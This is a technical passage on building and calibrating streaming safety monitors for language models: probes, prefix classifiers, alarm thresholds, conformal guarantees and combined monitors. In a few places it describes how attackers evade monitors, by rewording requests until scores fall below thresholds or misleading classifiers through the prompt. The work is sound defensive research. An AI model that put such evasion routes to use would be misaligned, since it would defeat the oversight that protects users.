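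Retraining can start with existing transcripts. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe partly on sessions that other models had produced, by running the recorded text through Beam and collecting Beam's activations. Li, Wu and colleagues tested this approach with Kelp. When they trained Kelp for Qwen3-8B, responses from the larger Qwen3-14B gave nearly the same accuracy as Qwen3-8B's own responses, while responses from Llama 3.1 8B gave noticeably lower accuracy. Mixing responses from several models narrowed the gap. A developer who replaces a model with a close relative can therefore probably train the first probe on old transcripts and add the new model's responses as they become available.

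## Building a monitor that reads the text

The developer of a text classifier has to decide what text it sees, how often it judges and what labels to train it on.

### The response alone or the whole exchange

Suppose a model answers, "Use the second one, and double the amount." This is harmless if the user asked about baking powder but may be dangerous if the user asked about poisons. No classifier that reads only the response can distinguish these cases, whereas an exchange classifier also reads the user's question.

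The response can also reveal a request that the user has hidden in a harmless-looking prompt, because the model usually has to work out what the user wants before it can answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their exchange classifier from a prompt classifier, without training it specifically for the new task. It classifies the prompt first, then reads the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it. The classifier caches its computation on earlier text, so each check processes only the new tokens.

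This classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced, because it used a larger model to read responses. But testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, and refusals on production traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. The old and new classifiers guarded different Claude models, which may explain part of the fall in refusals.

One drawback of an exchange classifier is that an attacker can try to mislead it directly through the prompt. This is harder when the classifier sees only the response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that a developer could run both kinds, though they tested the exchange classifier alone.

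### How often to judge

A classifier can check the output once at the end, after every sentence, after every batch of tokens, or at every token. Checking more often reduces how much harmful text gets through between checks, but the early checks have very little context.

*SentGuard* compares three arrangements by replaying responses that averaged 160 tokens, divided into 16 sentence-like chunks. Its classifier takes 36 milliseconds per check.

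| When the classifier judges | Checks | Delay added by checking |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the response ends | 1 | 36 ms |
| After each chunk, while the model waits | 16 | 576 ms |
| After each chunk, while the model writes the next | 16 | 36 ms |

The first arrangement makes the user either wait for the whole response or read it unchecked, although it appears to add little overhead. The third delays the response only by the time the final check takes, because the classifier judges a ten-token chunk faster than the model writes one. Above about 280 tokens per second, the model writes chunks faster than the classifier can judge them, and at 320 tokens per second the simulated delay rose to 103 milliseconds.

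Frequent checks can also waste a lot of computation if the classifier rereads the response from the beginning each time. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of text classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, simulates a classifier that does this every 32 tokens. On a 320-token response, the classifier runs ten times and reads 1,760 tokens in total, or 5.5 times the length of the response. The multiple rises to about 50 for a 3,200-token response, which requires 100 checks.

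Qwen's streaming version reads each token once and outputs a new score after each one, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response. Monitors like this can be fast enough to score every token. *Predict, Don't React* measured decision times between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, and even the slowest monitor was slightly faster than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generating text.

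Single-token scores are erratic, so developers usually require more than one unsafe token before stopping a response. Qwen's monitor requires two in a row. The Streaming Content Monitor, from Li, Sheng and colleagues, stops after *k* harmful tokens anywhere in the response. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced recall from about 99% to 91%.

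Counting flagged tokens across the whole response could cause false alarms when responses are long. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, a 5,000-token response will contain about five false flags. Requiring the flags to be close together avoids many of these false alarms.

### Labels for unfinished text

Classifiers trained on complete responses can do badly on incomplete ones. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whole responses, then ran it on each successive prefix. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, fell from 93% to 79%, and it flagged 37% of the harmless responses. Training on prefixes helps. On one benchmark, adding partial responses to *SentGuard*'s training data raised the share of harmful responses it caught in the first sentence from 54% to 83%.

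But each prefix needs a label, and copying the whole response's label onto every prefix marks harmless openings as harmful, as the previous section explained. Labelling tokens by hand is expensive, and people often disagree about where the harm begins.

Li and colleagues labeled the 29,000 exchanges in their FineHarm dataset in two steps. A language model labeled each sentence as harmful or harmless, and software then marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful. If a response about burglary includes "Wait until the guard leaves on Tuesday", the words marked harmful include "guard" and "Tuesday". The monitor also sees such words in harmless sentences, so it has to use some context, but these labels could easily teach it to react to particular words.

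Their training also links the tokens to the whole response, because a harmful response should contain at least one harmful token. If *r* is the monitor's score for the whole response and *m* is its highest score for any token, the added loss is

−log(1 − *r* + *r* × *m*).

When *r* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.2, the loss is about 1.27. Raising *m* to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09, so training pushes the monitor to find a token that supports its overall verdict. Without this term, the macro F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 98% to 93%.

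The largest version reached a macro F1 of 97%. The researchers report that their monitor raised the alarm after reading, on average, only 18% of a harmful response. These test responses came from the same dataset as the training data. *NExT-Guard* tested the largest version on three other sets of responses, where its F1 for harmful responses averaged only 75%. Some of that drop may come from different definitions of harm.

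### Labels from possible endings

The Qwen team located the start of harm in a harmful response by having several language models continue each prefix of it. A classifier then judged the completed responses. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, another language model judged the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what came next. This second test was necessary because the models may write harmful endings even for a harmless prefix. The team marked the start of harm at the first token where both tests gave an unsafe result, and gave every later token the response's label.

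The resulting monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, is a language model with one added classifier for prompts and another for each response token. On English responses, the version with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 of 81%, compared with 84% for a similar classifier that reads complete responses. In a test on 813 responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the monitor raised its first alarm within that sentence 86% of the time. When responses included the model's reasoning, it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of them.

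*Predict, Don't React* leaves out the second test because its monitor, StreamGuard, is meant to predict harm. Four language models each write four continuations of a prefix, and the label is the average harm score of the 16 completed responses. If 12 score 1 and 4 score 0, the label is 0.75. A bland opening gets a low label when most of its likely endings are harmless, even if the original response turned harmful.

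On the same 813 responses, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the marked sentence, compared with 89.9% for Qwen's monitor. StreamGuard missed 4.9%, and Qwen's monitor missed 7.9%. Both flagged about 4.5% of harmless responses chosen because they resembled harmful ones. Forecasting therefore caught about 22 more responses in time, a fairly small improvement.

### Judging whole sentences

*SentGuard* trains a 4-billion-parameter model on prefixes that end at a sentence boundary. Its dataset, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 full and partial conversations labelled safe, uncertain or unsafe. *SentGuard* takes more samples near the first unsafe sentence, where the monitor most needs to learn to tell safe text from unsafe.

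Its results varied a lot around the averages given earlier. It caught 98% of harmful responses within two sentences on one benchmark and 84% on another. The share of harmless responses it flagged ranged from about 4% to 15%.

Stopping early also saves the computation the main model would have used for the rest of the response. The average saving ranged from 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response across five benchmarks. The monitor seems to have stopped responses after roughly 16 to 23 tokens on every benchmark, so the savings were larger where the responses were longer.

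On ordinary traffic, stopping harmful responses early won't save as much compute as the monitor uses. If one response in 1,000 is harmful and stopping it saves 451 tokens, the average saving is less than half a token per response. The main benefit is that the user sees less harmful text.

### Using a classifier's own activations

*NExT-Guard* needs no labels for prefixes. It takes a classifier trained on complete responses and reads its activations as the text arrives. Because these activations belong to the classifier, unlike those used by the probes in the previous section, the method works on text from any model.

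A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of mostly zeros, makes them easier to use. Each entry, or feature, often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The developers ran labelled safe and unsafe examples through the classifier, recorded each feature's highest value in each example, and scored the feature by

*s* = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

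A feature scores well if it is consistently stronger in unsafe examples. The monitor typically keeps the 32 highest-scoring features. At each token, it multiplies each feature's value by its score, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

*NExT-Guard* had an average F1 of 90.8% on prompts and 84.3% on responses, against 84.4% and 77.0% for the best competing streaming monitors. However, the prompt scores listed for Qwen's monitors are close to those of their lenient setting, which treats controversial material as safe. In Qwen's own report, the largest monitor averages 90.3% on the same three benchmarks in the strict setting, almost as high as *NExT-Guard*'s average. The lead on responses comes entirely from one benchmark, where *NExT-Guard* scored 88.8% and the best competitor 63.7%. On another, it did worse than most competitors.

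### Foresight or a reaction to keywords?

An alarm that comes before any harmful text may be a good prediction or a mistake that happened to be right. Li and colleagues describe a response that condemns poaching and then, after the word "However", gives instructions for it. Their monitor detected the shift, which looks like good prediction. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a monitor stops a response about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose".

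*NExT-Guard*'s comparison on 300 responses, described earlier, suggests that monitors may often react to keywords. The two monitors that tended to stop before any unsafe text appeared, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, were both trained on token labels. *NExT-Guard*'s own alarms were spread through the responses much like the human marks.

That is weaker evidence for *NExT-Guard* than it looks, because a monitor that fires too early on some responses and too late on others can produce the same overall spread.

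The early alarms from Qwen's monitor don't necessarily conflict with the Qwen team's finding that 86% of first alarms came in the right sentence. *Predict, Don't React* points out that the unsafe sentence was the first one in 91% of the team's examples. An alarm can't come a sentence too early if the harm is in the first sentence, so the test provides little evidence about premature stopping.

The prompt may also explain some early alarms. In FineHarm, nearly 99% of the harmful responses answered harmful prompts, while 63% of the harmless responses answered harmless prompts. A monitor that reads the prompt could often succeed by recognising a harmful request and checking that the response doesn't open with a refusal. This is a sensible way to predict harm, but it will work less well when the prompt disguises the request.

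A developer can test whether the monitor's alarms predict harm by having the deployed model continue each prefix at which the monitor fired, say, 20 times. If 18 of the continuations are harmful, the alarm probably did predict harm. If only two are, the monitor was probably reacting to something superficial, such as a keyword. The developer should also generate 20 responses from the prompt alone. If 18 of those are also harmful, the prefix added little information beyond the prompt.

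The developer also needs harmless responses that use the same vocabulary as the harmful ones, such as overdose-prevention leaflets. A monitor that flagged the first token of every response would score perfectly on timing, and only the harmless examples would show its false positives.

*Predict, Don't React* shows why both measurements matter. Labelling each prefix by its worst continuation instead of the average raised the share of alarms that came in time from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms on harmless look-alikes from 4.5% to 6.8%. The monitor had become quicker partly because it raised alarms more readily.

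A monitor that stops responses early will stop some harmless ones, even if its forecasts are accurate. If it correctly estimates that a prefix has an 80% chance of turning harmful, one in five such responses would have been harmless. It therefore makes sense to use early alarms to trigger another check.

### Checking an alarm before stopping the response

*FreoStream* adds such a check to the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which has 0.6 billion parameters. When the monitor flags a token, a second copy of the model, with a small set of extra trained weights, predicts a summary of the rest of the response, then reasons about the whole response and gives its own verdict. The software stops the response only if both verdicts are unsafe.

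Wang and colleagues also trained the original monitor further to catch disguised attacks more often. They tested the two changes separately with GPT-4o as the guarded model, using both sensitive but harmless requests and prompts rewritten to get past safeguards.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| With further training only | 28.7% | 12.0% |
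| With the second check only | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| With both | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The second check accounts for almost all of the fall in false alarms, but it lets through a few more attacks. It can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch attacks the first monitor missed. The large fall in false alarms suggests that sensitive wording triggered many of the original ones.

Further training explains the better detection, but the method may matter less than the data. It combines an update *s*, computed from token-level safety labels, with the part of a second update, from the reasoning examples, that lies in the same direction. That part equals *c* × *s* for some number *c*, so at the researchers' chosen setting the combined update is

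*s* + *c* × *s* = (1 + *c*) × *s*.

It still lies along *s*, so the reasoning examples mainly change the size of the step. Much of the improvement may come from training on more attacks, with labels from the larger Qwen monitor.

The second check runs while the main model keeps writing. Wang and colleagues found that total running time stayed close to the original monitor's, but the check can generate up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict. A short response could finish before the check does, so the operator still has to hold back the text after the first alarm to keep the user from seeing it.

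## Setting the alarm threshold

A probe or text classifier produces a score, and the developer has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. If the threshold is above the highest possible score, the monitor never fires, and if it is zero, the monitor flags everything. Any threshold in between misses some violations and raises some false alarms. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a threshold chosen to catch harm early stopped 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of harmless ones.

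### How false alarms add up over a response

Suppose a monitor scores every token and wrongly flags a harmless one with probability *a*. If its errors are independent, all *n* tokens of a harmless response pass with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

For a response of 500 tokens, this gives:

| False-alarm rate per token | Harmless responses flagged |
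|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.05% |

If harmless responses are about 500 tokens long and errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless tokens would interrupt about two in five of those responses. To interrupt only one in 2,000, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one token per million.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A harmless essay about the Tokyo subway attack might trigger a monitor at thirty tokens, while a pasta recipe triggers it at none, so the same number of false alarms affects fewer responses than if they were spread evenly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold whatever the correlation. If *a* is the false-alarm rate per token and *n* is the number of tokens in a response, the rate per response is between *a* and *n* × *a*. With a rate of 0.1%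 per token and 500 tokens, it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

*SentGuard* reports that a Qwen classifier had an F1 of 95.3% on one benchmark when it judged complete responses. When it judged the same benchmark's responses after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. The accumulation of false alarms over repeated checks probably explains only part of this, since the classifier was built for complete responses. Still, a developer who had tested it only on complete responses would have missed the problem.

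The developer can set the threshold without modeling the correlation. A response raises an alarm if its highest score passes the threshold, so the developer can run the monitor over several thousand harmless responses, exactly as it will run in production, record the highest score in each, and choose the threshold from those scores. If the monitor smooths its scores, the developer should record the highest smoothed score. For an agent that may retry a task several times, the developer should record the highest score from each whole task.

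In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect when a model is about to get stuck repeating itself. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of healthy responses. On two of the three models, the first alarm usually came before the repetition began.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a service produces one million responses, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per response.

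- The monitor catches 100 × 0.95 = 95 harmful responses.
- It also flags 999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 500 harmless ones.

Only 16% of the alarms are correct. In general, if a share *π* of responses is harmful, the recall is *r* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are correct is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Perfect recall would raise the 16% only to 17%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 28%. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects network break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

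Security teams often see a much smaller share of true alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A more accurate classifier wouldn't remove these alerts, because the rule itself covers harmless activity.

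The share of correct alarms also depends on who is using the service. If 10,000 of the million responses went to attackers, the same monitor would raise 9,500 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 95% would be correct. Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of harmful examples than live traffic, so they can make a monitor's alarms look much more reliable than they will be.

Five false alarms for each harmful response caught may be acceptable for a monitor that detects instructions for making a nerve agent, but too many for one that detects swearing. The developer should also consider how many extra catches and false alarms the next change in threshold would produce. For example, if a lower threshold doubles the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and raises recall from 95% to 97%, it catches two more harmful responses and interrupts 500 more harmless ones, or 250 for each extra catch.

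A monitor with a low overall false alarm rate can also flag one group far more often than others. If chemistry coursework makes up 1% of harmless traffic and attracts all the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.05% means a 5% rate for chemistry coursework. In one of Gao's tests on agents, a monitor without access to activations flagged 2.67% of safe cases overall but 14.29% of those involving Slack, although there were only two false alarms, both in the Slack cases.

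### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who wants the monitor to flag at most 0.05% of harmless responses can collect 20,000 harmless responses and choose the threshold that flags ten of them. This threshold will be roughly right, but the sample may be unrepresentative by chance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) accounts for this with risk control, a family of methods that use a set of labelled examples, called the calibration set, to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a target.

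One of the two methods they use, from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), keeps the rate below the target on average. Let *n* be the number of safe responses in the calibration set, *k* the number that a given threshold flags, and *ε* the target. The developer takes the lowest threshold for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *k*/*n* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*,

which simplifies to

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*.

(Schirmer and colleagues' scores measure safety instead of harm, so they take the highest threshold and raise an alarm when a score falls below it.)

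The extra 1 accounts for the next live response. If that response is safe and comes from the same source as the *n* calibration responses, it is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 places when they are all ranked by their highest scores. It raises an alarm only if it lands in the top *k* + 1, which has a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

This rule sets a minimum sample size. Even if the threshold flags none of the calibration responses, 1/(*n* + 1) must be no more than 0.0005, so the developer needs at least 1,999 safe responses. With fewer, the monitor can meet the guarantee only by never raising an alarm. With exactly 1,999, the threshold must equal the highest score in the set, so a single response with an unusually high score could raise it enough to ruin the monitor's recall.

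### Control on average and control with high confidence

"On average" here means across all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected, but the developer has only one. With 1,999 responses and a threshold at the highest score, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 0.05% if none of those responses came from the highest-scoring 0.05% of harmless traffic. The probability of that is

(1 − 0.0005)¹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 37%.

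By the same calculation, the true rate has about a 14% chance of being more than double the target. The average across calibration sets still matches the target because other sets would have given rates well below 0.05%.

The second method limits the chance of exceeding the target to a level *δ* that the developer chooses, such as 5%. If the threshold flags nothing in the calibration set, the condition is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ ≤ *δ*, or

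*n* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *ε*).

For a target of 0.05% and 95% confidence, this requires 5,990 safe responses, three times as many as before. With more data, both methods let the threshold flag some calibration responses:

| Safe responses in the calibration set | Flags allowed, control on average | Flags allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,999 | 0 | No usable threshold |
| 5,990 | 1 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 9 | 4 |
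| 100,000 | 49 | 38 |

The last column uses the exact calculation for yes-or-no errors. Schirmer and colleagues use a more general bound that may allow slightly fewer flags. A large service can collect 100,000 responses without difficulty, so high confidence is probably worth the small loss of recall.

Reviewers need to label only the highest-scoring responses in the sample, because the others don't affect the threshold. If nobody reviews the sample, the developer can treat all of it as safe and keep nearly the same guarantee. Any harmful responses in it will push the threshold up, which reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. For example, if one response in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 20,000 will contain about two, which could use up two of the nine flags allowed.

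The high-confidence guarantee also requires the responses to be independent. A thousand answers to one customer's nearly identical prompts provide much less information than a thousand answers to different people. In one of Gao's experiments, the calibration set contained only 23 independent safe tasks. Even a 10% target needed 29, so Gao set no threshold.

Coarse scores also make the threshold hard to adjust finely, because a small change can do nothing or reclassify a large batch of inputs at once. In *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose language models scoring emails for phishing used only 10 or 11 different values. For Claude Sonnet 4, conformal calibration cut the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

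Bista and colleagues also tried two common methods for turning scores into accurate probabilities. At low false-alarm rates, the resulting probabilities led to the same decisions as the raw scores. Making a score of 5% mean a 5% chance of harm has other uses, but it doesn't determine how many harmless responses will exceed the threshold.

### What a false-alarm guarantee leaves out

Limiting false alarms does not guarantee any level of recall. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual agent runs, so a randomly chosen harmful run had about a 92% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC can be high despite such a failure because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds, including many that produce far too many false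 alarms to be usable.

AUROC also doesn't measure how early a monitor raises an alarm. De Negri and colleagues found that a rule that checks whether a response has reached its maximum length had an almost perfect AUROC for detecting repetition, but this rule can't raise an alarm until the model has used its whole token budget. Developers should therefore compare monitors by their recall at the intended false-alarm rate and by when they raise alarms.

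The developer can instead guarantee recall. Schirmer and colleagues apply the same rules to harmful examples, choosing the highest threshold that keeps misses below a target. In their tests on mathematical reasoning, strict limits on misses led to many false alarms. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) extends the idea to language models with no adjustable score. The method searches for instructions that keep the model's missed-attack rate below a certified limit while letting through as many harmless requests as possible.

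These guarantees can require little data because the targets are usually looser. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 5% of attacks, the developer needs only 59 independent examples if the monitor catches all of them. The examples must also represent future attacks, which makes them hard to find.

### Evidence that builds up step by step

A threshold based on each response's highest score already accounts for checking at every token, because the calibration included the same checks. Another approach, sequential testing, uses an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against the response being safe.

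Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets, sentence by sentence, that a response is harmful. The monitor gives each sentence a high or low score. High scores go to 40% of the sentences in harmful responses and 20% of those in safe ones. A high score therefore multiplies the gambler's money by 40/20 = 2, and a low score multiplies it by 60/80 = 0.75. If the response is safe, the average multiplier is

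0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the response is harmful, the average multiplier is 1.25 and the money tends to grow. More generally, the gambler's money after *t* steps is

*M*ₜ = *p*(scores so far, if harmful) / *p*(scores so far, if safe).

In a fair game, the gambler can't raise the average payout above £1 by choosing when to stop. Suppose the gambler plans to stop at £2,000 and reaches it with probability *p* when responses are safe. The average payout is then at least 2,000 × *p*, so *p* can be at most 1/2,000, or 0.05%. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which limits the chance of ever reaching 1/*α* to at most *α*, however long the response is and however often the monitor checks. In the example, eleven high scores in a row would raise an alarm, since 2¹¹ is 2,048.

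In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to predict whether an agent's run will fail. If they knew the two probabilities exactly, no other e-process would accumulate evidence against failing runs faster on average. In practice, they have to estimate the ratio by training a small classifier for each step, so the game may not be quite fair. A version that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm target on two of the three datasets they discuss in detail.

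Their recommended version therefore sets the threshold from a calibration set, using the highest ratio in each successful run. Its guarantee comes from the same kind of calibration as a simple threshold's. The e-process adds a score that combines all the earlier ones, which may help if individual scores are noisy.

An e-process's guarantee also covers only what it tests. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses an e-process to judge when a model has written enough of an answer to stop. Even with an added correctness check, 10.9% of the answers stopped this way were wrong.

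### Simple thresholds against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues compared their two simple thresholds with two versions of E-valuator, one using Ville's inequality and the other a calibrated threshold. All four received the same scores and calibration data. The tests covered wrong answers to maths problems, conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model, and the FineHarm exchanges.

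All the monitors kept false alarms within their targets, except that the version using Ville's inequality exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on maths answers from the small model Mistral 7B.

Neither approach had consistently better recall. The simple thresholds caught the largest share of harmful responses on FineHarm, while the calibrated version of E-valuator had the highest recall in the adversarial conversations. On maths, the calibrated version did about as well as the simple threshold with high confidence.

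The simple thresholds raised alarms earlier than the sequential tests. On maths, they flagged wrong answers about halfway through on average, and the sequential tests did so much later. But these averages include only the failures each monitor caught, which can make a monitor look slower because it catches more failures. Suppose monitor A catches 60 of 100 failures, all halfway through the response. Monitor B catches the same 60 at the same point, and another 20 when the response is 90% complete. B's average delay is 60% of the response and A's is 50%, even though B was never later than A.

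Sadhuka and colleagues averaged the delay over all failing runs and found the opposite. On maths problems with a 30% false-alarm target, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8. On a question-answering dataset with a 40% target, its recall was 78%, compared with 36% for a simple calibrated threshold. The two groups used different models to produce the scores, so the way they measured delay may not fully explain the disagreement.

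A simple threshold is probably the better starting point because it needs no extra classifiers and is easy to recalibrate. Neither study shows which method is better at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, since both compare the methods at target rates of several per cent or more.

The scores made a bigger difference than the choice of test. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, recall was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on examples from the same dataset. It stayed below 80% on the adversarial conversations, where the scores came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

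The researchers also tried replacing the external scoring model with the monitored model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation. They scored each reasoning step by the probability of its least likely token, assuming that a model assigns lower probabilities when it makes a mistake. On Mistral's maths answers, with a false-alarm target of about 30%, recall was around 50% with these probabilities and over 90% with the external model. Token probabilities may be even less useful for detecting harm, because a model can assign a high probability to the next word in a dangerous recipe.

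### When live traffic differs from the calibration set

All the calibration guarantees assume that the calibration data resemble live traffic. Control on average formally requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and live responses together wouldn't change their joint distribution. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that this assumption is hard to justify for deployed models, because users adapt to earlier answers, developers update the models, and there are changes in the documents and tools the models use. Xie suggests that after a large shift, the operator may need to suspend the old guarantee and recalibrate.

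Even a modest difference between the tasks used to set a threshold and the tasks being monitored can raise the false-alarm rate. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on one group of agent tasks, but the monitors flagged between 18.7% and 20% of safe cases on other tasks from the same benchmark, although nobody was adapting attacks to them. If both groups had come from the same source, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%.

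A threshold can also flag less traffic in production than it did in calibration. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the thresholds for three of Anthropic's systems using a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, and the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. Users got fewer refusals as a result, but a lower threshold might have caught more attacks while keeping refusals within 0.1% of traffic.

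An adversary can break the assumption on purpose. A false-alarm guarantee may still hold up reasonably well, because most harmless users have no reason to trigger alarms, though someone could flood a service with harmless prompts designed to do so. A guarantee on missed attacks is much weaker, because attackers are trying to defeat the monitor. An attacker can keep rewording a request until its score falls below the threshold, and the successful version may look nothing like the attacks in the calibration set.

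## Combining activation and text monitors

An attacker who rewords a request until a probe's score falls below its threshold may still set off a text classifier, so running both can catch more attacks. But the developer has to decide what happens when the two disagree. The software can raise an alarm if either monitor fires, or only if both do. It can add their scores and apply one threshold to the total. Or it can run them as a cascade, in which the monitor that uses less compute checks everything and the other checks only the cases the first one flags.

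### Either monitor or both

Suppose a probe and a text classifier each have 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1% per response, and their errors are independent, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

Suppose each monitor catches 90% of harmful responses and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If either alarm is enough to flag a response, both monitors miss a harmful response 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so recall is 99%. The false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2% because a harmless response has two chances to cause a false alarm. If the software requires both alarms, recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

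For a million responses, of which 100 are harmful:

| Rule | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 |
| Either | 99 | 19,898 |
| Both | 81 | 100 |

Compared with a single monitor, requiring both alarms gives up nine catches and removes 99% of the false alarms.

Raising an alarm when either monitor does moves the system towards violation-completeness, which means missing no violations. One violation-complete monitor is enough to achieve this, but the system is sound, meaning it raises no false alarms, only if both monitors are. Raising an alarm only when both monitors do moves the system towards soundness. One sound monitor is then enough to prevent all false alarms, but the system is violation-complete only if both monitors are.

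The choice between the "either" and "both" rules matters when one of the monitors checks an exact condition. A monitor that fires only when an agent deletes a file without a backup raises no false alarms if its log is accurate. Adding it to a probe under the "either" rule catches more violations without adding false alarms. Under the "both" rule, a proven violation could go unflagged because the probe missed it.

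### Why adding scores works better

The developer can also change the thresholds, so the figures above don't show which rule is best. For a fair comparison, the developer would set the thresholds so that every rule has the same false-alarm rate, then see which has the highest recall.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, answers this. Imagine sorting responses into bins by their pair of scores, *x* from the probe and *y* from the text classifier. Flagging a bin has a cost, which is the share of harmless responses that fall into it, and a benefit, which is the share of harmful ones. The developer has a fixed budget of false alarms and should spend it on the bins with the most benefit per unit of cost. That ratio is the likelihood ratio:

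Λ(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*, *y* | harmful) / *p*(*x*, *y* | harmless).

Any other rule with the same false-alarm budget flags some bins with a lower ratio while leaving out some with a higher one. Replacing those lower-ratio bins with higher-ratio bins that produce the same number of false alarms would catch more harmful responses.

If the two scores are independent among harmful responses and also among harmless ones, each probability in Λ is a product of two simpler ones. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

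log Λ(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x* | harmful) / *p*(*x* | harmless)] + log [*p*(*y* | harmful) / *p*(*y* | harmless)].

The best possible rule therefore adds the two log-likelihood ratios and flags a response if the total passes a threshold.

In the example, an alarm from one monitor multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9/0.01 = 90, and no alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1. When only one monitor fires, the odds therefore rise by a factor of about 9. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, the chance that this one is harmful is still only about 0.09%. When both fire, the odds rise by a factor of 8,100 and the chance is about 45%.

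If two equally good monitors output only yes or no, adding their evidence leaves the same choice as before, between raising an alarm when either output is yes and raising one only when both are. Graded scores make adding more useful, because two fairly high scores can raise an alarm even if neither would alone, and a very low score from one monitor can cancel a high score from the other.

A classifier's logit can usually replace the log-likelihood ratio. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate for data like its training set, its logit equals the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant, which only shifts the threshold. Many classifiers are overconfident or underconfident, but the developer can partly correct this by weighting each logit.

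The table shows how much adding helps if the scores of harmless and harmful responses follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for one monitor to have 90% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. The whole system's false-alarm rate is 1% throughout the table.

| Rule | False-alarm rate of each monitor | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 90.0% |
| Either | 0.5% | 97.7% |
| Both | 10% | 98.0% |
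| Add the scores | One threshold on the total | 99.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a second, independent monitor. Adding the two monitors' scores together then cuts the remaining misses from about 2% to 0.3%.

### When both monitors make the same mistakes

Real monitors often fail on the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact chance that two safeguards both fail on the same input. If the monitors miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful responses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss

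*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

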